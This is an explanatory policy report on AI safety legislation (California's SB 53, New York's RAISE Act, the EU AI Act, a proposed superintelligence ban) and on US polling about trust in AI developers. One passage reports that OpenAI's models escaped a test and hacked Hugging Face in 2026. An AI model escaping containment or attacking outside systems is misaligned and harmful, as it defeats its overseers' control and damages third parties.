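# How Public Trust in AI Developers Affects the Political Chances of AI Safety Regulation

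## AI developers, safety rules and political feasibility

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind agents that write code or do office work with little supervision. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A hospital that buys access to one of these models is an employer that uses AI, not an AI developer. A nurse there may resent the new scheduling software but have no opinion about the company that trained the model inside it.

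Over the past few years, legislators in US states, Congress and the European Union have written rules for AI developers. The rules address frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and severe harms such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human directs, or a system that escapes its developer's control. Because the rules constrain large and wealthy companies, whether they pass depends partly on what voters and organized groups think of those companies. Distrust might help the rules pass, since people have less reason to ask for rules on a company they would trust without them. It might also have very little effect, or lead people to support a quite different law. Unions matter because they have members, money and lobbyists, and because many workers have their own reasons to be wary of AI.

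### Three kinds of rule

Pollsters who ask about "regulating AI", and politicians who promise "guardrails", often run together laws that different people want for different reasons.

Frontier safety rules are laws for AI developers, meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models. They include required testing, incident reporting, outside audits, licensing and limits on training. They apply to very few companies.

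Workplace AI rules limit how employers may use AI to monitor, automatically dismiss or replace staff, regardless of who made the software. California's SB 7 of 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Such a law can apply to a warehouse running a crude scoring program, but it does not address whether a frontier model can help a terrorist design a pathogen.

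Other rules cover data centers, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run their models. They govern where companies may build, how much electricity and water they may use, and who pays for the power lines. These rules affect developers only indirectly, through the supply of computing power, but they directly affect construction workers and anyone who pays an electricity bill.

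A single bill can mix all three kinds of rule. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress legislates to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, the conditions for lifting the halt include AI safety standards, protection of workers from economic displacement, no increase in electricity costs, and no harm to communities or the environment. The bill is therefore a data center rule whose conditions mostly belong to the other two kinds. The percentage of voters who support it in a poll does not show whether they want cheaper electricity, secure jobs or protection from an AI system that nobody controls.

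### What the main frontier safety laws require

California enacted the first American law of this kind when Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from control.

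A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its tests for dangerous capabilities, its thresholds and its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against covered employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The state's Attorney General enforces these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

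California's AI safety law is mostly a disclosure law. No official approves a model before release, and the developer sets its own thresholds. The developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what a company has promised. In a September 2026 dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

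SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover these events, apparently because the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds).

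New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is close to the Californian law, but developers do not have to comply until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers now face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York goes further than California because a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services can write additional rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI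 Models* (2026) explains. Officials could therefore tighten the details without a new vote in the legislature. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including American companies. These providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the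 European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American state has given a regulator comparable power over frontier models.

On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors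 call "the corporate death penalty".

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most writers would call artificial general intelligence and rank below superintelligence. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a Reason opinion piece against the bill, Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors' own press release credits existing models with that ability and with another listed trait, hacking into computers. On that reading, the bill would outlaw frontier models already in use. Casar has said that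 it would not pause all AI systems, which may be true but does not answer an objection about frontier systems.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

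### What trust consists of

Trust is a willingness to rely on an actor one cannot control. The usual account comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), in which the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued that people decide whether to trust another party based on how they perceive its ability, benevolence and integrity. In other words, people consider whether the party is good at the job, whether it cares what happens to them, and whether it tells the truth and keeps its promises.

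People can trust an AI developer's skill without trusting it to put safety ahead of profit. A lawyer who drafts contracts with ChatGPT all day relies on OpenAI's skill, but she may strongly doubt that the company would hold back a profitable model if its own tests found a danger. If a pollster asked whether she trusts OpenAI, she could accurately answer yes or no.

The rules a person finds adequate should depend on which component of trust is missing. Someone who doubts the developers' competence has a reason to want tests and licenses, while someone who doubts their goodwill will look for penalties large enough to change what is profitable. Someone who thinks the companies lie has little reason to be satisfied with reports that companies write about themselves. Such reports are the main thing SB 53 produces, though the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk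 and protects employee whistleblowers. These are inferences from the definition of trust, and surveys that measure only "trust" in general cannot test them.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had in mind people who work together and can, within limits, decide how much to depend on each other. The public has less control over its exposure to AI developers. A person who distrusts a bank can move her money, but a person who distrusts OpenAI and deletes its app would still be as exposed as its keenest user if a frontier model contributed to a pandemic. Because avoiding the company's products would not protect her, distrust gives her a reason to seek political action that she lacks with most consumer products.

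### From trust to law

Political feasibility is the chance that a particular rule is enacted and survives, given public opinion, organized interests and the steps at which opponents can block it. It depends partly on what the rule requires. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, and a year later he signed SB 53. Because the rule had changed as well as the year, the two decisions do not show that AI safety regulation in general went from infeasible to feasible. Casar seems to reason the same way about his own proposal. In November 2026 he spoke of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican votes.

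The main threat to enacted state AI laws is preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one such plan in the House. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. If passed, the Senate bill would replace existing state rules with a stronger federal power, and whether that improved frontier safety would depend on how officials used it.

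Public distrust of AI developers leads to law in four steps, and failure at any one of them is enough to keep widespread distrust from affecting legislation. First, people form a view of the developers. Second, some of those who distrust them conclude that the government should constrain them, though others may trust the government no better, or fear that rules would give China the lead. Third, someone must vote, donate, strike or lobby because they want rules. Much depends on salience, the weight an issue has when people vote or take political action. If a majority favors testing but would never change its vote over it, a legislator has little reason to defy a well-funded opponent. Finally, the proposed rules have to get through committees, two chambers, a governor or president and perhaps the courts.

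California lawmakers also treated public trust as something a safety rule can produce. The Legislature presents transparency as a means to public trust in SB 53's opening findings, and Newsom's office said the law "builds public trust" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2025). If they are right, a modest law could reassure people enough to weaken demand for a stricter one. SB 53 may not have that effect, because it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so citizens will not be able to read them.

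One of two rival expectations about workers is that distrust of AI companies will lead them to support frontier safety rules. A warehouse worker who believes that these companies would risk other people's lives for profit has the same opponent as a campaigner who fears a loss of control over AI. Her union can also offer that campaigner thousands of members spread across legislators' districts, which a small research nonprofit cannot.

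Workers who distrust AI developers may focus on their own jobs, demanding protection against automated dismissal, a say before management brings in new software, or a job guarantee. Data centers divide workers further, because members of the building trades (the construction unions, including electricians, plumbers and carpenters) earn wages from building them, while other workers mainly see the effect on their electricity bills. A union can push for only a limited number of bills in a legislative session. If it spends its effort on dismissals, it has less for outside audits of frontier models, so growing distrust among workers might not make frontier safety rules any more feasible.

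The two expectations can both be true. A union can sign a letter in favor of a frontier AI bill and still spend its whole lobbying budget on a workplace bill. Endorsing a bill takes little effort, so better evidence comes from cases in which workers or their unions had to rank their demands or gave up something they wanted. Sponsors of bills like the data center moratorium try to avoid this ranking by putting the demands in one package. The package may attract the supporters of each demand, but it may equally bring their opponents together. An electrician with two years of work on a data center site has a reason to oppose the moratorium even if she distrusts every company that will use the building.

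## How surveys measure trust in AI developers, and what Americans say

Pollsters ask Americans about AI and trust almost every month, but rarely about AI developers specifically. They ask about chatbot answers, AI in general, "businesses", individual brands, or the people who run the best-known firms. Someone can trust one of these and not another, so a percentage means little without knowing which one the pollster asked about.

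### What the question is about

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they can trust the information that AI generates. Of these, 21% said most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. The question is about accuracy, so someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a court case may answer "hardly ever" without having any view of OpenAI's honesty.

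The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked about conduct instead. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports its survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23. When asked how much confidence they had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% said they had little or none.

The apparent rise in distrust from 59% in Pew's February results to 76% in Quinnipiac's March results is not real, because the polls asked about different subjects and used different answer scales. Quinnipiac's 76% includes everyone who trusts AI's information "only some of the time", an answer that a satisfied user who checks AI's results might well give. Pew's 59% leaves out the 25% who had "some" confidence in companies.

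Pew's wording also covers companies that only use AI, so a respondent may have her own employer in mind. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University asks whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, a wording even more likely to bring employers to mind. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) measures trust in developers more directly. It asked 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 whether they trusted "the technology companies developing AI systems" to adequately prioritize safety. 70% distrusted the companies, 12% trusted them and 19% were unsure. But Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its question offered no middle answer.

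Questions about AI in general measure trust in developers even less directly. Days before Pew's survey, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, almost the same as Pew's figure for companies. But 35% trusted AI at least a fair amount, while only 8% in Pew's survey had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies. Trust also depends on the task. In a poll that ended on April 2, YouGov (2026) found that 32% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones.

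### Companies, government and party

Americans have even less confidence in the government, which would have to supervise AI companies, than in the companies themselves. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. The figure for companies was 59% in both surveys. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that it held steady only because Democrats and Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party, moved in opposite directions.

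| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

In 2024, Republicans were more skeptical of government than Democrats by 16 points, but by 2026 Democrats were more skeptical by 13 points. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys, so the most likely explanation is that people answer partly based on who is in office. If so, the 67% is not a settled judgment on whether government can regulate AI, and the parties could switch positions again after another change of president.

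It is less obvious why views of companies should follow the same pattern. In the Harris Poll's yearly reputation ranking, made with the news site Axios, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is 12 points higher now (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, has a gap of only 1 point (The Washington Times, 2026). Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Perhaps Republicans have warmed to the companies that get on with the administration, and not to AI developers in general. But the evidence for this is weak, because Anthropic is only one company and has no earlier score for comparison.

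### How the middle answers change the result

Pollsters often summarize answers as net trust, the percentage of people who trust an institution minus the percentage who distrust it. The result depends heavily on how they classify people who give a middle answer.

When Pew asked about companies, 2% of adults had a great deal of confidence, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure. If "some" counts as neutral, 8% trust companies and 59% distrust them, so net trust is −51. If an analyst drops the neutral and unsure answers and recalculates the percentages among the remaining 67%, trust becomes 12% (8 out of 67), distrust becomes 88% (59 out of 67), and net trust falls to −76, even though no one's answer has changed.

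Leaving "some" off the questionnaire could change net trust, because the people who chose it would have to pick another answer. Net trust would stay at −51 if they split evenly between trust and distrust, and would rise to −26 if they all moved to the trusting side. Gallup and the polling company Morning Consult count "some" as trust, so Gallup's figure for people who trust businesses with AI, 27%, should be compared with 33% in Pew's data (the 8% plus the 25% who chose "some"). The large gap between 27% and 8% comes mostly from this difference in scoring.

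"Don't know" answers matter most for named companies, because many Americans have never thought about them. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents Morning Consult polling from March and April 2026 on whether people trusted each brand to do the right thing. For OpenAI, 32% trusted it at least somewhat, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic, the figures were 17%, 9%, and 73%. Net trust is nearly equal, at +9 for OpenAI and +8 for Anthropic, but among people who had an opinion, it is about +16 for OpenAI and +31 for Anthropic.

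The same arithmetic helps explain why the Harris ranking put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th out of 100 companies. The Harris Poll (2026) lets people rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with, so the ranking describes Anthropic's reputation among a minority. The score also combines six aspects of reputation, so it does not measure trust alone. A legislator would learn more from the 73% about how voters would react to an attack on the company.

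### The people in charge

Will Johnson of The Harris Poll wrote in Time in October 2026 that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests (Johnson 2026, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*). The question behind this finding is about goodwill. In YouGov's November 13 question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), respondents decide whether trustworthiness means skill, goodwill or honesty.

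Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that 13% of Americans trust the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" to make decisions about AI, while 34% trust them "not at all". The release compares that 13% with the 54% who trust independent scientists, but the 54% also includes people who trust scientists "some". Scientists may well be far ahead, but not by the 41 points these figures suggest.

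The most negative results come from a summer 2026 poll by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab. It asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly, and most respondents distrusted each leader. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). TechSpot reported that 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

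There are two reasons not to treat these as national figures. First, the respondents were aged 18 to 34, which Lahiri's account leaves out, and young adults are unusually suspicious of AI companies. Second, almost no one was recorded as having no opinion. About 75% distrusted Amodei and 24% trusted him, yet a few months earlier 73% of adults had no opinion of the company he runs. Young people follow AI news more than older people do, and there was plenty of it that summer, but it is hard to believe that virtually all of them had formed a view of Amodei. More likely, the pollsters pressed respondents to choose, and many who knew only that he runs an AI company gave their opinion of AI companies.

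When a poll lets people say they have no opinion, many do. In a Morning Consult survey for Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman of OpenAI, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Altman's ratings were 26% favorable and 30% unfavorable, while Zuckerberg's were 34% and 49%. Altman's smaller gap may be due more to people not knowing him than to people liking him, and it could widen as more people learn who he is.

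### AI companies beside other industries

Morning Consult tracks distrust of more than 3,000 brands in 198 categories and adjusts for how many people know each brand. AI is the tenth most distrusted category, with average distrust of 25.5%. Tobacco is first at 32.2%, chemicals second at 29.2%, and social media is just below AI at 25.4%. Waxing and hard seltzer also rank above AI, so a high rank does not by itself make an industry a political target. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people view AI firms negatively but are far more hostile to tobacco and gambling.

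The comparison looks different when surveys ask specifically who can be trusted to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults this on May 6, 2026, and AI companies had net trust of −14. Banks (−7) and "your employer" (−6) did better, while large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and the federal government (−28) did worse. AI companies were somewhere in the middle of a long list of institutions, nearly all of which people distrust with AI.

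The company that reported the −14 also found an average net trust of +8.5 across ten leading AI brands. The two results are compatible because the questions differ. People asked about a brand think of a familiar product, and the large share with no opinion pulls the average towards zero. People asked about "AI companies" and responsibility are judging a group they know mainly from the news. The second question seems the better guide to support for frontier safety rules, since the laws address companies' conduct and not the quality of their apps.

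### Samples and sponsors

Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and Pew recruits its panel from random samples of home addresses. Both methods produce probability samples, in which nearly every adult has some chance of selection that the pollster can estimate. YouGov uses opt-in samples of people who have signed up to take surveys online, and selects and weights them to resemble the population. Demand Progress also used web panels.

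Opt-in panels pose a particular problem for questions about AI. People who volunteer for online surveys spend time online, so they may use AI more, and trust it more, than others of the same age, sex and education. Weighting by those traits would not remove the difference. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of adults used chatbots, and Morning Consult found the same share in April, which is a rough but reassuring check.

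Even a randomly selected sample can be skewed by who chooses to respond. Of the people Pew approached in its recruitment surveys, 12% responded. Of those it then invited to the panel, 74% agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the active members who received this survey completed it. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew also weights its results, but if people who refuse surveys are more suspicious of large institutions, every poll in this section understates distrust. The margin of error, 1.6 points for Pew's survey, covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling.

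A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order, and which answers to publish. The Demand Progress question, about whether companies "adequately" prioritize safety, invites a critical answer from people who had not been thinking about safety. In the Tech Oversight survey, respondents rated Altman and Zuckerberg before being reminded that technology leaders had dined at the White House, so the reminder cannot have affected those ratings, though it could have influenced later answers. Commercial pollsters also have interests. Morning Consult, which sells brand tracking, tells potential customers in its report that consumer distrust is "a growing threat".

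Surveys consistently find that more people doubt that AI companies act responsibly than are confident that they do. This holds for both probability and opt-in samples, and whether or not an advocacy group sponsored them, so the low level of trust is not an artifact of these differences. The size of the gap is uncertain, and differences of ten points between pollsters deserve little attention.

### More use without more trust

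Trust has been low for years, and its recent movements are modest. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Morning Consult's average for AI brands also rose and then fell, peaking at about 12 points in October 2025 and declining to 8.5 by April 2026. Pew asked about companies only twice, in August 2024 and February 2026, so it could have missed a rise and fall in between.

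The sharpest drop in Gallup's data is among adults under 30. In one year, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust among Republicans fell too, from 41% to 35%, though they remain the most trusting political group. Pew found that Republicans have grown more confident, but the two findings are compatible because Pew's comparison starts a year earlier and includes companies that develop AI.

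The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023. It was 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The share was 37% in 2021, and almost all of what Lahiri describes as a sharp rise took place between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Meanwhile, AI use has grown quickly. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, even though the older question counted anyone who had ever tried one. Quinnipiac found that the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while trust in AI's information barely changed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025.

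Part of the explanation is that trust depends on goodwill and honesty as well as ability. When Morning Consult showed respondents a list of statements about AI companies, 24% agreed that the products help people do their jobs more effectively. That was about twice the share who agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit harm (13%) or that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy (12%). The opposite statement about leaders, that untrustworthy people run these companies, drew 28%, so at least 60% of respondents endorsed neither.

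Using a chatbot also takes little trust when the user can easily check the result, as when a student asks for a summary of a chapter she has read. This explains only some of the use, however, since Washington AI Network found that just 34% of daily users always verify what AI tells them. Others may have little choice because their employer has built a chatbot into the company's software, and they can use it without trusting its maker. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks.

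Avoiding AI is not a reliable sign of distrust either. In a Pew survey, 60% of adults who do not use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, while 45% cited doubts about accuracy. People who lack interest may start using a chatbot as soon as it becomes convenient, without changing their opinion of the developers.

The heaviest users trust the companies more. In the Washington AI Network survey, 18% of Americans used AI several times a day, and 44% of that group trusted AI chief executives, compared with 34% who trusted Congress. But the national average has not risen as use has grown since 2025, as it should have if use itself created trust. Perhaps enthusiasts started using AI first and later users are warier. Or use may build some trust, but news of layoffs and of chatbots harming vulnerable people, which Laughlin notes was frequent in late 2025, may have canceled the effect.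 To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to follow the same people from before they began using AI.

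## Whether distrust is concentrated among workers

A coalition between unions and supporters of frontier safety rules would be easier to build if workers distrusted AI developers more than other people do. An August 2026 poll of workers by Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group, found large differences by income and education in who uses AI and who expects to gain from it. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork said the poll showed "yet another class divide", but it included no question about whether workers trust the companies that develop AI.

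### Who counts as a worker

People who speak of workers' distrust usually mean manual workers, people with low incomes or no degree, union members, or people whose jobs AI could do. A broader definition, anyone with a job, includes lawyers and chief executives and covers 63% of the adults in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll.

These groups overlap only partly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 15% of employed graduates called their job blue-collar, 23% of employed people without a degree called theirs white-collar, and a quarter of all employed people chose "something else". A unionized electrician without a degree may earn more than a non-union paralegal with one, and AI can do much less of the electrician's work.

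Occupational exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist, tends to be higher in office jobs than in manual ones. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees and found that differences in AI use between occupations roughly matched differences in exposure. By early 2026, about 60% of people in technology and mathematical work used AI frequently, compared with 15% in hospitality, travel and food. Frequent use was also more common among people earning over $180,000 (46%) than among those earning under $48,000 (19%). Distrust should therefore be strongest among well-paid office workers if exposure causes it, but among people whose jobs AI affects least if low pay does.

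### Manual and office workers

Quinnipiac found that 73% of blue-collar workers and 71% of white-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. About 34% of the 800 employed respondents (272 people) called their jobs blue-collar, and 39% (312 people) called theirs white-collar. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points for two simple random samples of that size, or about 9 points after allowing for weighting, based on the margin Quinnipiac gives for all employed respondents. The two-point gap is therefore too small to show that the groups differ. Quinnipiac would have needed about forty times as many workers to detect a gap of that size reliably.

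Even a real gap in expectations about job losses would not have shown a gap in trust, since someone may expect AI to eliminate jobs because she thinks its developers are competent. Responses to other questions in the same poll are more varied.

| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | White-collar | Blue-collar | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 71% | 73% | 73% | 68% |
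| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed only) | 32% | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 50% | 59% | 51% | 58% |
| Can hardly ever trust AI's information | no figure | no figure | 19% | 32% |
| People leading AI development do not represent my interests | no figure | no figure | 54% | 43% |

White-collar workers were somewhat more worried about their own jobs. The ten-point gap only just exceeds the margin of error, but 60% of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all, compared with 41% of white-collar workers, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. This is to be expected if people know roughly which jobs AI can do. Blue-collar workers were nonetheless more likely to think that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That gap is within the margin of error, so the poll does not establish that they are more hostile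 to AI. It does suggest that feeling safer at work has not made them noticeably friendlier to it.

### Education and income

Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) is better suited to comparisons of this kind because it sampled only the labor force. It covered 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one, drawn from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. Of these, 51% thought that widespread use of AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Another 27% expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 6% expected workers to benefit most, and 14% thought nobody would benefit.

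The class differences appear when workers describe their own jobs. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Among college graduates, 46% thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. By income, the figures were 40% for those earning more than $100,000 and 19% for those earning less than $50,000.

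Views of the whole economy did not divide in this way. Asked to choose between two statements, 67% of workers said AI will make the worker experience worse, by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure to produce, rather than free them from repetitive tasks. Groundwork reports that this view was consistent across education and income groups. The question allowed no middle answer, and the negative statement combined two complaints, so the 67% probably includes people with mixed feelings. When Ipsos asked about the effect on people's own line of work, 36% called it positive, 28% negative, and 34% saw no effect.

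Groundwork Collaborative, which campaigns on economic inequality, overstates what workers said in its poll. In *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, its vice president Elizabeth Pancotti says that workers "report AI putting more pressure on productivity", but the workers were predicting AI's effects across the economy rather than reporting what it had done to them.

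Other polls also find that general worry about AI differs little by education. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans had that fear in June, and that the share was fairly even across age, gender and education groups. In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 44% of white graduates and 43% of white non-graduates were pessimistic about AI's future development.

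Whether more educated people trust AI more depends on the question asked. NORC found in November 2025 that 61% of graduates had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 41% of people with no more than a high school education. Much of this gap is associated with AI use. In the same survey, 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of the least educated group, and about 68% of all users trusted AI's information, compared with only 20% of non-users. If education affected trust only through the share of people who use AI, these figures would produce about two-thirds of the gap NORC found. But this calculation does not show that using AI makes people trust it, because people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

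Quinnipiac's question about who leads AI development comes closer to measuring trust in developers, and graduates are more critical on it. Quinnipiac asked whether AI development "is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Among graduates, 54% said no, 4% said yes, and 40% did not know enough to say. Among people without a degree, 43% said no, 5% said yes, and 49% did not know enough. About nine in ten of those who gave a view in each group said no, so the gap comes almost entirely from more graduates having an opinion. The share of people with an opinion could change quickly. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of all adults who answered no rose from 37% to 47% in a year, while the share who did not know enough fell from 54% to 46%.

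The two results fit the distinction between ability and goodwill. People with less education are more doubtful about the accuracy of AI's answers, but not more likely to say that the people in charge are working against them. Party matters more than education on the second question, and 54% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said that AI's leaders do not represent their interests.

Income is more clearly linked to the demand for job protection. The Heldrich Center for Workforce Development's *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024) reports a November 2023 survey of 1,038 adults, including 737 workers. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 54% of workers earning less than $50,000 thought it very important for the federal government to ensure that AI does not cost American workers their jobs, compared with 35% of those earning more than $100,000.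 This 19-point gap is probably real, since it would exceed the margin of error even if each income group contained only 150 workers. The Heldrich Center, part of Rutgers University, has a less obvious stake in the answer than a campaign group. But its question is about preventing job losses, which a law on testing frontier models would not do.

The survey is also three years old, and the pattern of worry may have changed. In 2023, 45% of workers in the lowest income group feared that AI would eliminate their own job, compared with 18% in the highest. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 30% of employed people with household incomes below $50,000 reported a similar concern, as did 31% of those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000, compared with 21% of those with higher incomes. AI has become much better at office work since 2023, which may have narrowed the gap between income groups. But the two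 pollsters used different wording and samples, and some of these income groups are small.

### Surveys of the working class alone

Two surveys focused on working-class people's views of AI. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York. Majorities supported 17 of the 18 proposals for regulating AI in the survey. Support ranged from 91% for labeling AI-generated content to 38% for slowing the overall pace of AI development.

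If the 300 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be at most about 6 points. That is small enough to conclude that labeling was more popular than a slowdown, and that a slowdown lacked majority support in this group at the time. But we can't rank proposals with similar support or compare the three states, where samples of about 100 would each have a margin of 10 points. Short and Casper also report that 75% of all 5,400 responses were supportive, but because these came from only 300 people, that figure is much less certain than a result from 5,400 people would be.

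A larger sample would not have solved two other problems. The survey had no middle-class comparison group, so it cannot show whether working-class people are more favorable to regulation than anyone else. It also measured support for proposals, not trust in the companies they would affect. The research came partly out of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, many of whom want stricter rules for developers. The weak support for slowing AI is therefore perhaps the most credible finding, since the researchers had the least reason to hope for it.

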